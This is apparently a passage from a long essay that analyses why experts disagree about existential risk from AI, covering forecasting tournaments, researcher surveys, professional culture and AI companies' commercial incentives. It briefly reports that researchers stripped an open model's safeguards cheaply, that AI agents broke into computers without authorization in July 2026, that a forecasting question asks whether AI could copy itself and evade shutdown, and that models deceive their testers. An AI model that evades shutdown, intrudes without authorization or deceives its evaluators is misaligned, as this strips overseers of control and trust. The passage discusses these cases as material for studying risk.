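The scientist Michael Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks that many sceptics dismiss existential risk from AI altogether because they are used to technology that people control and so find stories about rogue machines implausible. He argues that this is a mistake, because the basic danger is the power that very capable AI would provide, whether a machine or a person ends up using it.

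He builds on Bostrom's "vulnerable world hypothesis", the idea that science may one day discover a cheap, easily made technology that could destroy civilisation. We don't know whether such a technology is possible. If it is, AI that greatly speeds up science would probably find it sooner and reduce the expertise needed to use it. Some people would try to use it. In the 1990s leaders of the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo set out to bring about the apocalypse, and police later found enough of the nerve agent sarin to kill more than four million people. Their attacks killed only dozens, partly because they lacked competence that a perfectly obedient AI adviser could have given them.

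One answer is that developers train their models to refuse such requests. Nielsen replies that people can remove this training, and cites researchers who undid the safeguards of an openly available model for only a few hundred dollars. He has more respect for the answer that society will cope as it usually does, by controlling dangerous equipment, policing the few people who want to misuse it and using AI for defence. This approach has worked for thousands of inventions. But he worries that it needs time, and that even experts can be badly wrong about a sudden advance. Admiral William Leahy, who chaired the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, for example, told President Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

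Nielsen's claim about psychology rests mostly on people he has met. He names only Steven Pinker, who he thinks is irritated by stories about rogue machines but otherwise quite sympathetic to concern about existential risk. Researchers can't all be making this mistake, since most of those asked in Grace's 2023 survey thought the use of AI by dangerous groups deserved serious concern. But his point affects how we should read low estimates, because someone who answers "almost zero" to a question about loss of control may not have considered what people could do with AI that works exactly as intended.

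He also concludes that alignment helps companies sell more powerful systems sooner, because it makes AI more useful to customers, and that it does nothing to stop a terrorist whose AI obeys. Many safety researchers would dislike this conclusion. It seems too pessimistic about alignment as a whole, because a world with both rogue machines and terrorists would be worse than one with terrorists alone. But it is a fair reason not to treat alignment as the entire problem.

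### The claim of present harms

In July 2025 a Brookings commentary urged policymakers and researchers to spend most of their time and energy on more urgent problems than existential risk, because resources were limited and shrinking. It explained how a system with a badly specified task could go wrong, and called building general intelligence "extremely risky" until researchers make progress on that problem. But it said such systems were a long way off, which left "plenty of time".

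There is a strong case for addressing AI's present harms first. Fraud, biased decisions and fake videos already hurt people, and regulators can see whether a rule reduces them, but nobody can measure how much a given safety project lowers the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. A legislature with time for one AI bill this year may reasonably choose to address the present harms, which it understands better.

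The forecast is the weak part of this argument. Brookings wrote that there was "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. Within about a year, AI was writing most of the code at the leading companies, Amodei was describing how it sped up the development of its successors, and more than 1,100 employees had asked for tools to pace the automation of their own field. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that the systems of the next few years would probably drive more and more of their own development, according to The Next Web. Company staff may overstate how capable their systems are, and speeding up research is far from a runaway process. But Brookings's forecast is no longer a good reason to postpone the work.

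The competition for resources is also less direct than it sounds. An engineer who studies why models deceive their testers wouldn't otherwise spend the day investigating biased hiring software. Some work serves both purposes, and Brookings itself noted that research on the misbehaviour of current models might provide clues about later ones. Public attention is harder to share, and whether warnings about extinction actually draw it away from present harms is a question for evidence. Brookings came back to the subject in September 2026, when its scholars discussed what regulation would be necessary in *Is the AI existential threat real—and can regulatory action prevent it?*

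### What happens when informed people argue at length

Public arguments about AI risk are usually too short or too hostile to show whether discussion could settle anything. In autumn 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged Steven Pinker to a debate. Pinker declined because he thought live debates were confrontational, and the two exchanged open letters instead. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Alexander called Pinker's public writing on the subject "dishonorable". In late November, Pinker still distinguished AI safety from AI doom in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

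The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, created much better conditions for debate in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending about a month before ChatGPT came out. It included 80 experts on various threats to humanity and 89 superforecasters, who are generalists with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in scored tournaments. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then worked in mixed teams. The organisers paid for persuasive explanations as well as for accuracy.

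AI experts and superforecasters spent months trying to persuade each other, with little success. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12% and about 2%.

The institute then tried a smaller and more intensive format, an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. In April and May 2023 it recruited 11 people who were sceptical about existential risk from AI and 11 who were concerned. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts in relevant fields. The concerned participants were all experts, whom the organisers found through the effective altruism community and through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Because these experts were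 chosen for their concern, the study can't be used to estimate how common their opinions are.

The participants spent eight weeks reading, making forecasts and talking online and by video. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant 31. Over the eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little to do with that small fall, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

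These sceptics had worked on the question for the equivalent of two full weeks, and each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so ignorance is a poor explanation for the sceptics' low estimates. The definition of catastrophe may explain a little of the gap between their estimates and those of the AI researchers in Grace's survey. A catastrophe counted only if it caused extinction or a collapse lasting a million years, with fewer than a million people alive or a world economy below $1 trillion a year. Permanent disempowerment, which Grace's question included, didn't count on its own.

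### Where the two sides disagreed

The organisers asked participants to look for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would change their minds and, ideally, bring the two sides closer together. For instance, a concerned participant who put the risk at 25% might see a one-in-five chance of some reassuring development by 2030. Their estimate would fall to about 6% if it happened and rise to nearly 30% if it didn't.

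One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing their disagreement was whether independent testers would conclude by 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, obtain resources and evade attempts to shut it down. The organisers calculated that the answer would, on average, shrink the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Although the question is central to loss of control, its answer would settle only about a twentieth of the disagreement.

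Expectations about the more distant future mattered more. The two groups disagreed about how long AI would take to far exceed humans in every relevant field, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would remain hard even for an advanced AI, and how well society would respond. LeCun and Newport have doubts about the speed of progress, Kaplan about the goals, and Marcus about whether AI could kill everyone, while Narayanan and Kapoor are hopeful about society's response. Someone who is moderately doubtful on all four points ends up with a very low estimate of the risk. It isn't absurd to give each of the four steps a 20% chance, given the ones before it, or to give each a 67% chance. The first set of answers makes the combined chance 0.16%, close to the sceptics' estimate, and the second makes it about 20%.

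The sides also started from different assumptions. The sceptics tended to expect the world to change slowly, so they thought the rapid extinction of a species as widespread as ours was very unlikely. The concerned participants started from what happened to other species when a more intelligent one arrived, such as the large mammals that humans wiped out on most continents. They also gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps, which the sceptics considered a poor guide to the future. Nielsen explains the wider debate in a similar way. He compares it to early disputes about global warming, in which the leading scientists Arrhenius and Ångström reached opposite conclusions because they trusted different simplified models. Better models and observations eventually settled that dispute, and he thinks research on superintelligence is still at the early stage.

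The two sides made similar forecasts for the next thousand years. The median sceptic gave a 30% chance that AI would have severe negative effects on humanity, and the median concerned participant gave 40%. These effects included extinction, the loss of half the population, and average well-being below 4 out of 10.

A longer period alone can't explain why the sceptics' estimate rose from 0.12% to 30%. At the yearly risk implied by their estimate for 2100, the total over a thousand years would be less than 2%. They must have expected the danger to grow after 2100, or have been thinking mostly of harms less drastic than extinction. The agreement may therefore hide a difference about which bad outcome is likely. Still, the sceptics didn't believe advanced AI would be safe. Many found their own low estimates worryingly high, and one argued that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance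 of most of humanity dying as to a 25% chance.

### Whose forecasts have held up

In 2025 the institute compared the tournament's shorter-term forecasts with what had happened. Overall, the experts and the superforecasters were about equally accurate. Both groups expected much slower progress in AI than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off. In 2022 they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached it in July 2025. Across four questions about AI's performance, the superforecasters gave an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the experts 24.6%.

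This is evidence against the sceptics' assumption that the world usually changes slowly, at least for AI's abilities. It is weaker evidence about the other disagreements. A forecaster who underestimated how soon AI would win medals in mathematics could still be right that AI won't develop murderous goals, or that societies will react in time. The experts who did better were also wrong more than half the time, so their record gives no strong reason to trust their estimates for 2100.

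The question about copying and shutdown stays open until 2030. The break-ins of July 2026 showed that agents can get into computers without authorization, but to meet the test, a system would also have to keep running there while people tried to remove it.

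## Unfamiliarity and professional culture as explanations

The sceptics who debated AI risk for eight weeks knew the arguments for concern well and still kept their low estimates. But few AI researchers have spent that long on the question, so many of those who dismiss it may never have encountered a serious version of the arguments. Yampolskiy says that most AI researchers are the wrong experts, just as someone who knows everything about cement may not know where to put a building's emergency exits. He adds that many commentators seem completely unaware of the literature on AI risk.

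Another explanation is that the field's history produced a professional culture in which AI researchers distrust grand claims about intelligent machines, whether hopeful or frightening, and leave such talk to outsiders. This explanation and unfamiliarity could both be true, since people rarely read up on a subject they consider disreputable.

### A survey of beliefs and familiarity

Severin Field surveyed AI experts for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), asking what they believed about the risk and how well they knew the ideas behind it. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had papers at the NeurIPS conference, and 111 (about 10%) responded. All the respondents had taken graduate courses in machine learning or had at least a year of professional experience in it.

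To find out which beliefs to ask about, Field used the language model Claude to extract objections from 42 earlier interviews with AI researchers, then turned the commonest into nine statements. Respondents rated each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). AGI here meant AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The table gives the results for seven of the statements, with the share of all respondents who agreed and the average rating in each group:

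| Statement | Share agreeing | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
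| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |

People who thought future AIs would be tools without goals were also more likely to say that the risks were overstated and that we can always turn AI off, and they tended to want AGI sooner. Field calls this the view of AI as a "controllable tool". The opposite view, of AI as an "uncontrollable agent", is that AI will develop a drive to preserve itself and that researchers should worry about catastrophe. Respondents who thought nobody should ever build AGI gave the statement about turning AI off an average rating of 1.8, while those who wanted AGI soon gave it 3.4.

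Field describes these as two distinct worldviews, which goes further than the data. Correlated answers don't show that experts belong to two camps, just as the correlation between height and weight doesn't divide people into two types. Many experts must be somewhere in between. If 77% think researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% think people overstate those risks, at least 20% hold both opinions. The two are compatible, since an engineer can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and still want colleagues to guard against it. Such an engineer might sound dismissive when talking to a journalist, even if they sound careful in a design meeting.

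### What the familiarity scores measure

Field also tested how well respondents knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain intermediate goals, such as staying in operation, whatever their final goals are. Russell uses this idea to explain why a machine would resist being switched off.

The abstract of Field's paper mistakenly says that only 21% of the experts had heard of instrumental convergence. Respondents chose one of five options, from "never heard of it" to "know it well", and 21% is the share who knew the idea well or knew a fair amount about it. Another 63% had either never heard of it or had only heard of it, and the remaining 16% or so knew a little. At least 37% had therefore heard of the idea, and the true share is probably higher, because the 63% includes people who recognised the name but knew nothing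 more.

About 47% of respondents knew the broader idea of the alignment problem well or fairly well. The figure was 23% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Only 8% knew coherent extrapolated volition that well. This is the proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

These questions test vocabulary that the safety community invented, and someone can understand an idea without knowing its name. In Field's survey, about 43% of respondents had little or no familiarity with a term from ordinary machine learning, "empirical risk minimisation", which means choosing the model that makes the smallest average error on the training data. Many people who train models do some version of this every working day. The survey also found that 51% agreed that advanced AIs will develop drives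 for self-preservation and control, more than twice the share who knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, so at least some of them had accepted the conclusion without knowing the term well.

Respondents who knew the terms were more worried on average, but the link was weak. The correlation between knowing instrumental convergence and calling the risks overstated was −0.23, so familiarity accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. The link looks stronger in other comparisons. Among respondents who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the rest.

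The safety researchers account for some of that gap. They made up 9.3% of the sample, or about ten people, though the averages in the table fit a group of only seven. Most came from the Cambridge fellowship programme on which Field did the survey. None of those seven can have agreed that we can always turn AI off, because their average was 1.29, and presumably they all knew what scalable oversight was. About 26 respondents knew the term well or fairly well, and about four of them agreed with the statement. Without the seven safety researchers, that would be about four out of 19, or 21%, and the gap between people who knew the term and people who didn't would shrink from 26 percentage points to about 20.

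The remaining gap may exist because learning about the arguments makes people worry, or because worried people go looking for the arguments. Field concludes that some scepticism "may stem more from unfamiliarity" with the research than from disagreement with it. But in the much larger AI Impacts survey, researchers who had barely considered the subject gave the same median risk estimate as everyone else, which suggests that unfamiliarity alone doesn't produce low estimates.

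### Five minutes of reading

An experiment can separate these two causes better than a correlation can, and Field included a small one. The survey software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short passages to read. One was Russell's summary of the case for worrying about alignment. Another was Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies. The third was a vivid scenario of the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner. The last, which served as a baseline, was a news article about preventing the misuse of AI that didn't mention AGI or extinction. Respondents rated the nine statements before and after reading.

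Concern rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. Readers found Russell's passage the most convincing, yet it didn't change their answers significantly more than the news article did.

If people dismissed the risk mainly because they didn't know the arguments, we might expect a clear summary by a leading researcher to have had some effect. But this was a weak test. Only 87 people got past the reading, about 22 for each passage, so the survey could have missed a modest effect. The readings took less than five minutes, and few people change their view of a technology they work on that quickly. Some respondents also had specific complaints. One understood the argument but objected to the way the reading extended a trend line into the future, and pointed out that the same reasoning would predict transistors eventually becoming smaller than physics allows.

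### Ninety-seven conversations

In February and March 2022, Vael Gates, then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 97 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates selected 92 at random from people who had submitted papers to NeurIPS or ICML in 2021, and the other five were recommended. The invitations didn't specifically mention the dangers of advanced AI. Gates recalled that usually fewer than 5% of the conference authors agreed to take part, so the sample probably leans towards sociable people with free time.

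Gates presented two arguments to the researchers and discussed them. The first was that highly intelligent systems will fail to do exactly what their designers intended, and that this is dangerous. The second was that such systems will have an incentive to avoid being shut off. *Quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers* (Shermohammed and Gates, 2023) reports that opinion was fairly evenly split on both. Of the 95 people who discussed the first argument, 55 called it valid at some point. This figure is generous because it includes any who also rejected the argument at another point.

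The most common objections were about what engineers would do. Some researchers thought that people would solve alignment problems in the normal course of development, or would find them in testing before release. Others said that nobody would give a powerful system an objective that made it resist shutdown, or that human supervisors and other AI systems would stop it. Several pointed out that humans are badly aligned with one another too. Seventeen researchers were more worried about misuse. Among the 22% who thought AGI would never arrive, the most common reason was that they didn't see current progress leading to it.

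These reasons mostly address the question, and they share a belief that somebody competent will deal with the problem. Shermohammed and Gates found that many researchers assumed governments, leading companies or society were already dealing with the risk or would do so later. A researcher who believes this has little reason to study the risk personally and may find a question about it tiresome.

The interviews are also a better test of unfamiliarity than Field's list of terms, because Gates explained the arguments before asking for an opinion. About three-quarters of the researchers had heard of AI safety, but only 41% had heard of AI alignment. Knowing the subject beforehand made a small difference. Of the 56 or so who hadn't heard of alignment, 30, or a little over half, called the first argument valid, compared with a little over 60% of those who had heard of it.

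Gates asked 58 of the 97 researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. However, Gates tended not to ask people who seemed unmoved or annoyed. If nobody else changed their mind, the share of all 97 would be 25%. Nine of the 30 people who said at some point that AGI wouldn't happen also gave an estimate of when it might. Five or six months later, 42 of the 82 who replied to a follow-up email said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new at work.

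This is a much more hopeful result than Field's, but the two aren't directly comparable. Field compared ratings of the same statements before and after reading, while Gates relied on people's own reports of a conversation with a friendly interviewer who was concerned about the risk. There was no comparison group, and a "lasting effect" on someone's beliefs could mean greater doubt. Still, a long conversation, in which researchers can raise their own objections and hear a reply, seems likely to be more persuasive than a few pages of text.

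### Failed promises

David Krueger, an AI researcher, knew the arguments about power-seeking machines before he entered the field, and assumed that his future colleagues had good reasons for not worrying about them. After ten years he had changed his mind. In *Facing AI extinction*, published in New Scientist in April 2023, he argued that the main reasons for their lack of concern were cultural and historical. By 2012, several waves of hype had come to nothing, and most researchers had stopped asking what would happen if they replicated human intelligence. They worked instead on specific tasks such as driving.

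In 1965 Herbert Simon, a founder of AI, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill reported to the British government that AI had failed to meet its promises, and public funding for it in Britain collapsed. A boom in "expert systems", programs that applied rules taken from human specialists, ended similarly in the late 1980s. Researchers call these slumps AI winters. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, note that some people expected another one in the 2010s.

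This could have made researchers cautious. After a funding collapse, a scientist who talked about human-level machines risked reminding funders of the last failure, while one who proposed a better speech recogniser could show results within a few years. Warnings about superintelligence assume, as the old promises did, that the field will succeed, so researchers who had learned to distance themselves from those promises would naturally disown the warnings too.

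Krueger's evidence for this is his own experience. He cites no survey of why researchers avoided the question, and the link between past failures and later dismissal rests on testimony like his. Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, reports that Krueger thinks human extinction is "more likely than not" unless governments change course, so he may be too ready to attribute his colleagues' disagreement to culture. But Gates's interviews offer some independent support for the claim about narrow work. Most of the researchers hadn't thought about what AI would be like in fifty years, and nothing in their jobs encouraged them to. Among those who didn't want to work on alignment, some said it wasn't their problem, and others wanted to see examples in current systems first.

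### Two official reassurances

Official reports provide firmer evidence of what leading researchers would publicly endorse. The 2009 panel that expressed scepticism about "radical views" had 25 members, according to AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures*. They included Andrew Ng, Oren Etzioni and Thomas Dietterich, who all later criticised concern about AI risk or the surveys about it. Horvitz and Selman, who chaired the discussions, summarised them in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (2009).

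The panel reviewed earlier writing about an intelligence explosion. Its members doubted that one would happen or that people would lose control of intelligent systems on a large scale. They still thought more research on understanding and verifying the behaviour of complex systems would be valuable, and some wanted a more precise definition of an intelligence explosion so that people could study how likely it was. This position was less dismissive than many later slogans.

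The group that dealt with loss of control also suggested telling the public about "the low likelihood of the radical outcomes" and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Horvitz and Selman's summary gives hardly any of those reasons. The closest it comes is a comparison with the biologists who met in 1975, also at Asilomar in California, to discuss the risks of genetic engineering. The biologists faced sudden advances, whereas AI scientists openly called their own progress somewhat disappointing, given past hopes. This gives Krueger's account some written support, since it shows that leading researchers had those disappointments in mind when they discussed the danger.

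*Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (2016) was more reassuring. It came from the first panel of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a Stanford project that grew out of the 2009 meeting and publishes regular assessments of the field. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". Russell was right that the report gave no arguments for its remark about superhuman robots, but the panel did support its narrower claim about an imminent threat, on the grounds that nobody had built machines with long-term goals of their own or was likely to do so soon.

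The report's description of AI also fits what Krueger wrote about narrow ambitions. It says that AI systems are specialised for particular tasks and that each application needs years of research and "a careful, unique construction". That was true of most AI in 2016, but by 2026 a single model could translate, write software and prove theorems, so the panel, which was looking ahead to 2030, was wrong about something important.

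The panel also gave a practical reason for avoiding alarm. It warned that if society approached AI mainly with fear and suspicion, the resulting mistakes would slow development or drive it underground, and so hinder safety work. This might be true, but it concerns the effects of talking about the danger, not its size. People who believe the warning have a motive to sound calmer than they feel.

The two reports are not independent. Five of the 17 members of the 2016 panel had also been on the 2009 panel, as had four of the seven people on the committee that set up the study. The reports may also be a poor guide to what ordinary researchers thought. In Grace's first survey, also from 2016, the typical respondent saw a small chance of an extremely bad outcome. That opinion is compatible with thinking that no threat is imminent, but a newspaper reader who saw only the official report would have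 had little idea that researchers held it in private.

### Warnings from outsiders

Selman, who co-chaired the 2009 panel, recalled in *Intelligence Explosion*, a set of slides from about five years later, that the warnings had come from outside AI and that panel members had found them too alarmist. The panel's summary likewise attributes the concern to lay people, futurists and science-fiction writers. But the worry goes back to Turing and Good, so researchers in 2009 seem to have regarded a concern of computing's founders as one that outsiders had introduced.

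Sociologists use the term "boundary work" for the ways members of a profession decide which questions belong to it and who is competent to answer them. *Insiders and Outsiders in Research on Machine Learning and Society* (2021) applies the idea to research on how machine learning affects people. It describes two possible futures, one where the mainstream expels such research and one where the field expands to include it, and suggests that the outcome could depend on what insiders consider legitimate. The paper isn't about extinction, so it offers a plausible mechanism but no direct evidence that boundary work led researchers to dismiss loss of control.

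Critch and Krueger suggest more ordinary reasons why technical researchers had written so little about existential risk by 2020. Computer scientists had no tradition of discussing the harm their work might do. Critch and Krueger quote a 2018 statement in which a group of computing researchers compared this omission to doctors writing about a treatment's benefits and ignoring its side effects. Sensational press coverage, which relied heavily on science fiction, put some academics off the subject. Much of the relevant research also had present-day uses, so scientists explained it with everyday examples. Someone who studied how to interrupt a robot safely might write about factory accidents and never mention superintelligence. This silence may only reflect how people in the field write papers, though it looks like dismissal to outsiders.

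People who warn about AI risk have faced the same accusation. *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a 2023 editorial in Nature, quotes Amba Kak, director of the AI Now Institute, as saying that letters by industry leaders are "drawing boundaries around who counts as an expert". Yampolskiy also draws a boundary when he calls most AI researchers the wrong experts. Knowledge of the safety literature is relevant to the question, but if only people who have mastered it count as experts, most experts will be people who found it worrying enough to keep reading.

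### Whether weak machines explain it better

A simpler explanation for the scepticism of 2009 and 2016 is that AI wasn't very good. Robots could hardly see or hear, and translation programs made silly mistakes. Researchers who worked with such systems every day had a sensible reason to think superintelligence was far away, whether or not they had painful memories of past AI winters.

Selman's slides support this explanation. He reports that a good fraction of AI researchers changed their attitude within about five years of the panel, mainly because machine perception was finally starting to work. Hinton and Bengio also changed their minds after seeing what newer systems could do. If culture had been the main obstacle, better machines alone shouldn't have affected these people so much. Culture may still have delayed the change, for example by discouraging researchers from thinking about what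 would follow if progress sped up.

Age is another rough check. If researchers dismiss these questions because of painful experience with failed promises, those old enough to remember the AI winters should be the most dismissive. Gates, in *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, found no clear effect of age, and those who rejected the arguments may have been a couple of years younger on average. By contrast, Grace's 2022 survey suggested that people early in their careers were more concerned. Neither result rules out a cultural explanation, because supervisors can pass on an attitude to students who never lived through the events behind it.

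Gates also found that researchers who accepted the arguments tended to have published more highly cited work and to be at higher-ranked universities. The differences were moderate, and Gates looked at so many possible relationships that a few could have appeared by chance. Still, these differences count against the idea, common in the 2010s, that only people on the fringe of the field took the risk seriously.

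## Commercial and political interests as explanations

Unfamiliarity and professional culture may explain why a researcher in 2012 ignored the question of losing control. They explain much less about company heads in 2026, who have heard the arguments many times and have billions of dollars at stake. Critics often attribute what these people say to their interests, but in two opposite ways. Some think AI companies play the risk down to protect sales and avoid regulation. Others think the companies play it up to make their products seem powerful and to win rules that shut out rivals.

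### What each accusation predicts

If companies play down the risk out of commercial interest, the firms that regulation would hurt most should be the most dismissive. Their staff should sound more worried in private than in public, and researchers who don't depend on AI companies for their pay should be more worried than those who do.

If companies exaggerate the risk for commercial gain, we would expect the warnings to come from the market leaders, who can most easily afford to comply with new rules, and start-ups and their investors to dismiss the risk. We would also expect staff at the leading companies to be less worried in private than in public, and the companies themselves to ask for rules they already follow while avoiding any step that costs them much.

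People may also mostly say what they believe. In that case their private and public statements should roughly match, though a sincere executive might tone down a frightening opinion for a television interview. If people were more worried in private, that would be evidence against the idea that they exaggerate the risk in public, but it wouldn't show whether they were hiding a danger or just trying to sound reasonable.

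### What the companies want

Anthropic has made the most detailed proposals. In January 2026, according to Semafor, Amodei was warning against both "doomerism" and dismissiveness. By September he wanted the industry to slow down in three steps. First, each leading company would give outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have, which Anthropic promised to do immediately. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Third, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, all responded favourably on the day Amodei made the proposal.

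*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, testing and embedded evaluators, and would limit how fast AI can help build its own successors. Amodei suggested that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that the government have the power to block training or releases. He still rejected a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he didn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first.

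VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that other company leaders spoke up within hours. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman proposed shared limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence, with companies proving their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Hassabis endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control of AI. That week Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, said there was "no path forward without regulation".

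Nvidia's Jensen Huang would rather rely on existing laws than on new AI regulation (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects AI doomsday fears*). He also praised President Trump because he "saw through" warnings of AI doom (PC Gamer, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang tells Trump the president 'saw through' AI doomsaying*). Meta has been less outspoken. When technology companies met Trump in September to agree on voluntary safety measures, Mark Zuckerberg talked about audits and the need for public confidence (Open Magazine, *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*).

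Marc Andreessen, of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave one of the best-known dismissals by an investor in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*. He argued that AI has no wish to kill anyone because it is no more alive than a toaster. Russell's argument doesn't require a machine to be alive, so Andreessen's reply doesn't answer it.

| Company | Main commercial interest | Stated position |
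|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sells access to its AI models | Warns of loss of control; wants binding rules and a slower pace, but no general pause |
| OpenAI | Sells access to its AI models | Warns of loss of control; wants shared limits on superintelligence |
| Google DeepMind | Builds AI for Google, which earns most of its money from advertising | Supports a global pact to keep humans in control |
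| Meta | Sells advertising and develops its own AI models | Supports voluntary audits and controls |
| Nvidia | Sells chips to AI developers | Rejects extinction warnings; prefers existing laws |
| Andreessen Horowitz | Owns shares in many AI start-ups | Its co-founder dismissed the risk in 2023 |

The positions fit the companies' interests fairly well. Nvidia sells more chips when its customers race each other, and start-ups would struggle most with rules that are expensive to follow. Huang also has a more specific reason to dislike Amodei's proposals, because Amodei wants the United States to keep its export controls on China, which limit where Nvidia can sell its best chips.

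Commercial interests don't fully explain what AI executives say about risk. Google and Meta both earn most of their revenue from advertising and both build advanced AI, yet Google's Hassabis signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk, while Meta's Zuckerberg talks mostly about audits. Nvidia agreed in 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic, so if Amodei's warnings do raise Anthropic's value, Huang is hurting Nvidia's investment by disputing them. Some of the warnings also predate the businesses. Amodei was working on AI risks by 2016, about five years before he co-founded Anthropic.

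### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs Trump's science and technology council, called Amodei's November plan an obvious case. He argued that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of assessments and audits, while the many businesses that make small custom models can't.

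Fixed costs favour large companies. If audits cost $20 million a year, a company with $20 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of its revenue on them, while a company with $50 million in revenue spends 40% and may decide not to enter the market.

The strength of Sacks's objection depends on who has to comply. Amodei's outline is for frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, so it wouldn't cover a start-up that adapts someone else's model to sort invoices. Lawmakers could exempt anyone who spends less than a certain amount on training. A new company building a frontier model would need billions of dollars for computing, so a $20 million audit bill would be unlikely to stop it. The objection would be stronger if the rules also covered small models, which some safety advocates would like because anyone can download such models and remove their safeguards.

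People who favour regulation make the charge too. Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI*, called Trump a fool for saying that no regulation was needed, but didn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design it. Dave Karpf, who has spent years analysing technology executives' manifestos, thinks Amodei believes what he says. But Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, argued that every one of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, because the government would make rival companies adopt practices that Anthropic already had.

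Karpf's best example is the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf points out that the government's power backs those supervisors. An evaluator who works among Anthropic's engineers for a fifth of their pay will probably apply for a job there eventually. If Anthropic's funders pay the evaluator properly, the evaluator isn't independent. Karpf thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in fraud. The November proposal partly addresses his objection, since it would write evaluators into law, but somebody would still have to decide who pays them.

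Sacks thinks the rules would burden small companies too much, and Karpf thinks they would constrain Anthropic too little. Both could be right, because a law that copied Anthropic's existing practices would cost other companies more to follow than it would cost Anthropic, which would have to change very little.

In September, Sacks also told the companies to slow down without asking for anything in return, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). He wanted product liability, under which companies pay for the harm their products cause, to discipline the industry. This would avoid an approval system that large companies could dominate. But liability is a much better answer to the ordinary harms of AI than to the irreversible loss of control Amodei was warning about, because a company can't pay more than it owns and there might be no working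 court left to sue it in.

Sacks's challenge to slow down anyway is harder to dismiss. A company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival, which is a fair but also convenient reason to want rules that bind everyone. Amodei himself wrote that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

Anthropic has made some sacrifices on its own by letting in outside evaluators, postponing the release of some models and delaying the main training of its next one by six weeks. Six weeks is significant in such a fast race, but it's a small sacrifice for a company that thinks its technology could escape control. Karpf observed in September that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay the sale.

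### Whether the warnings paid off

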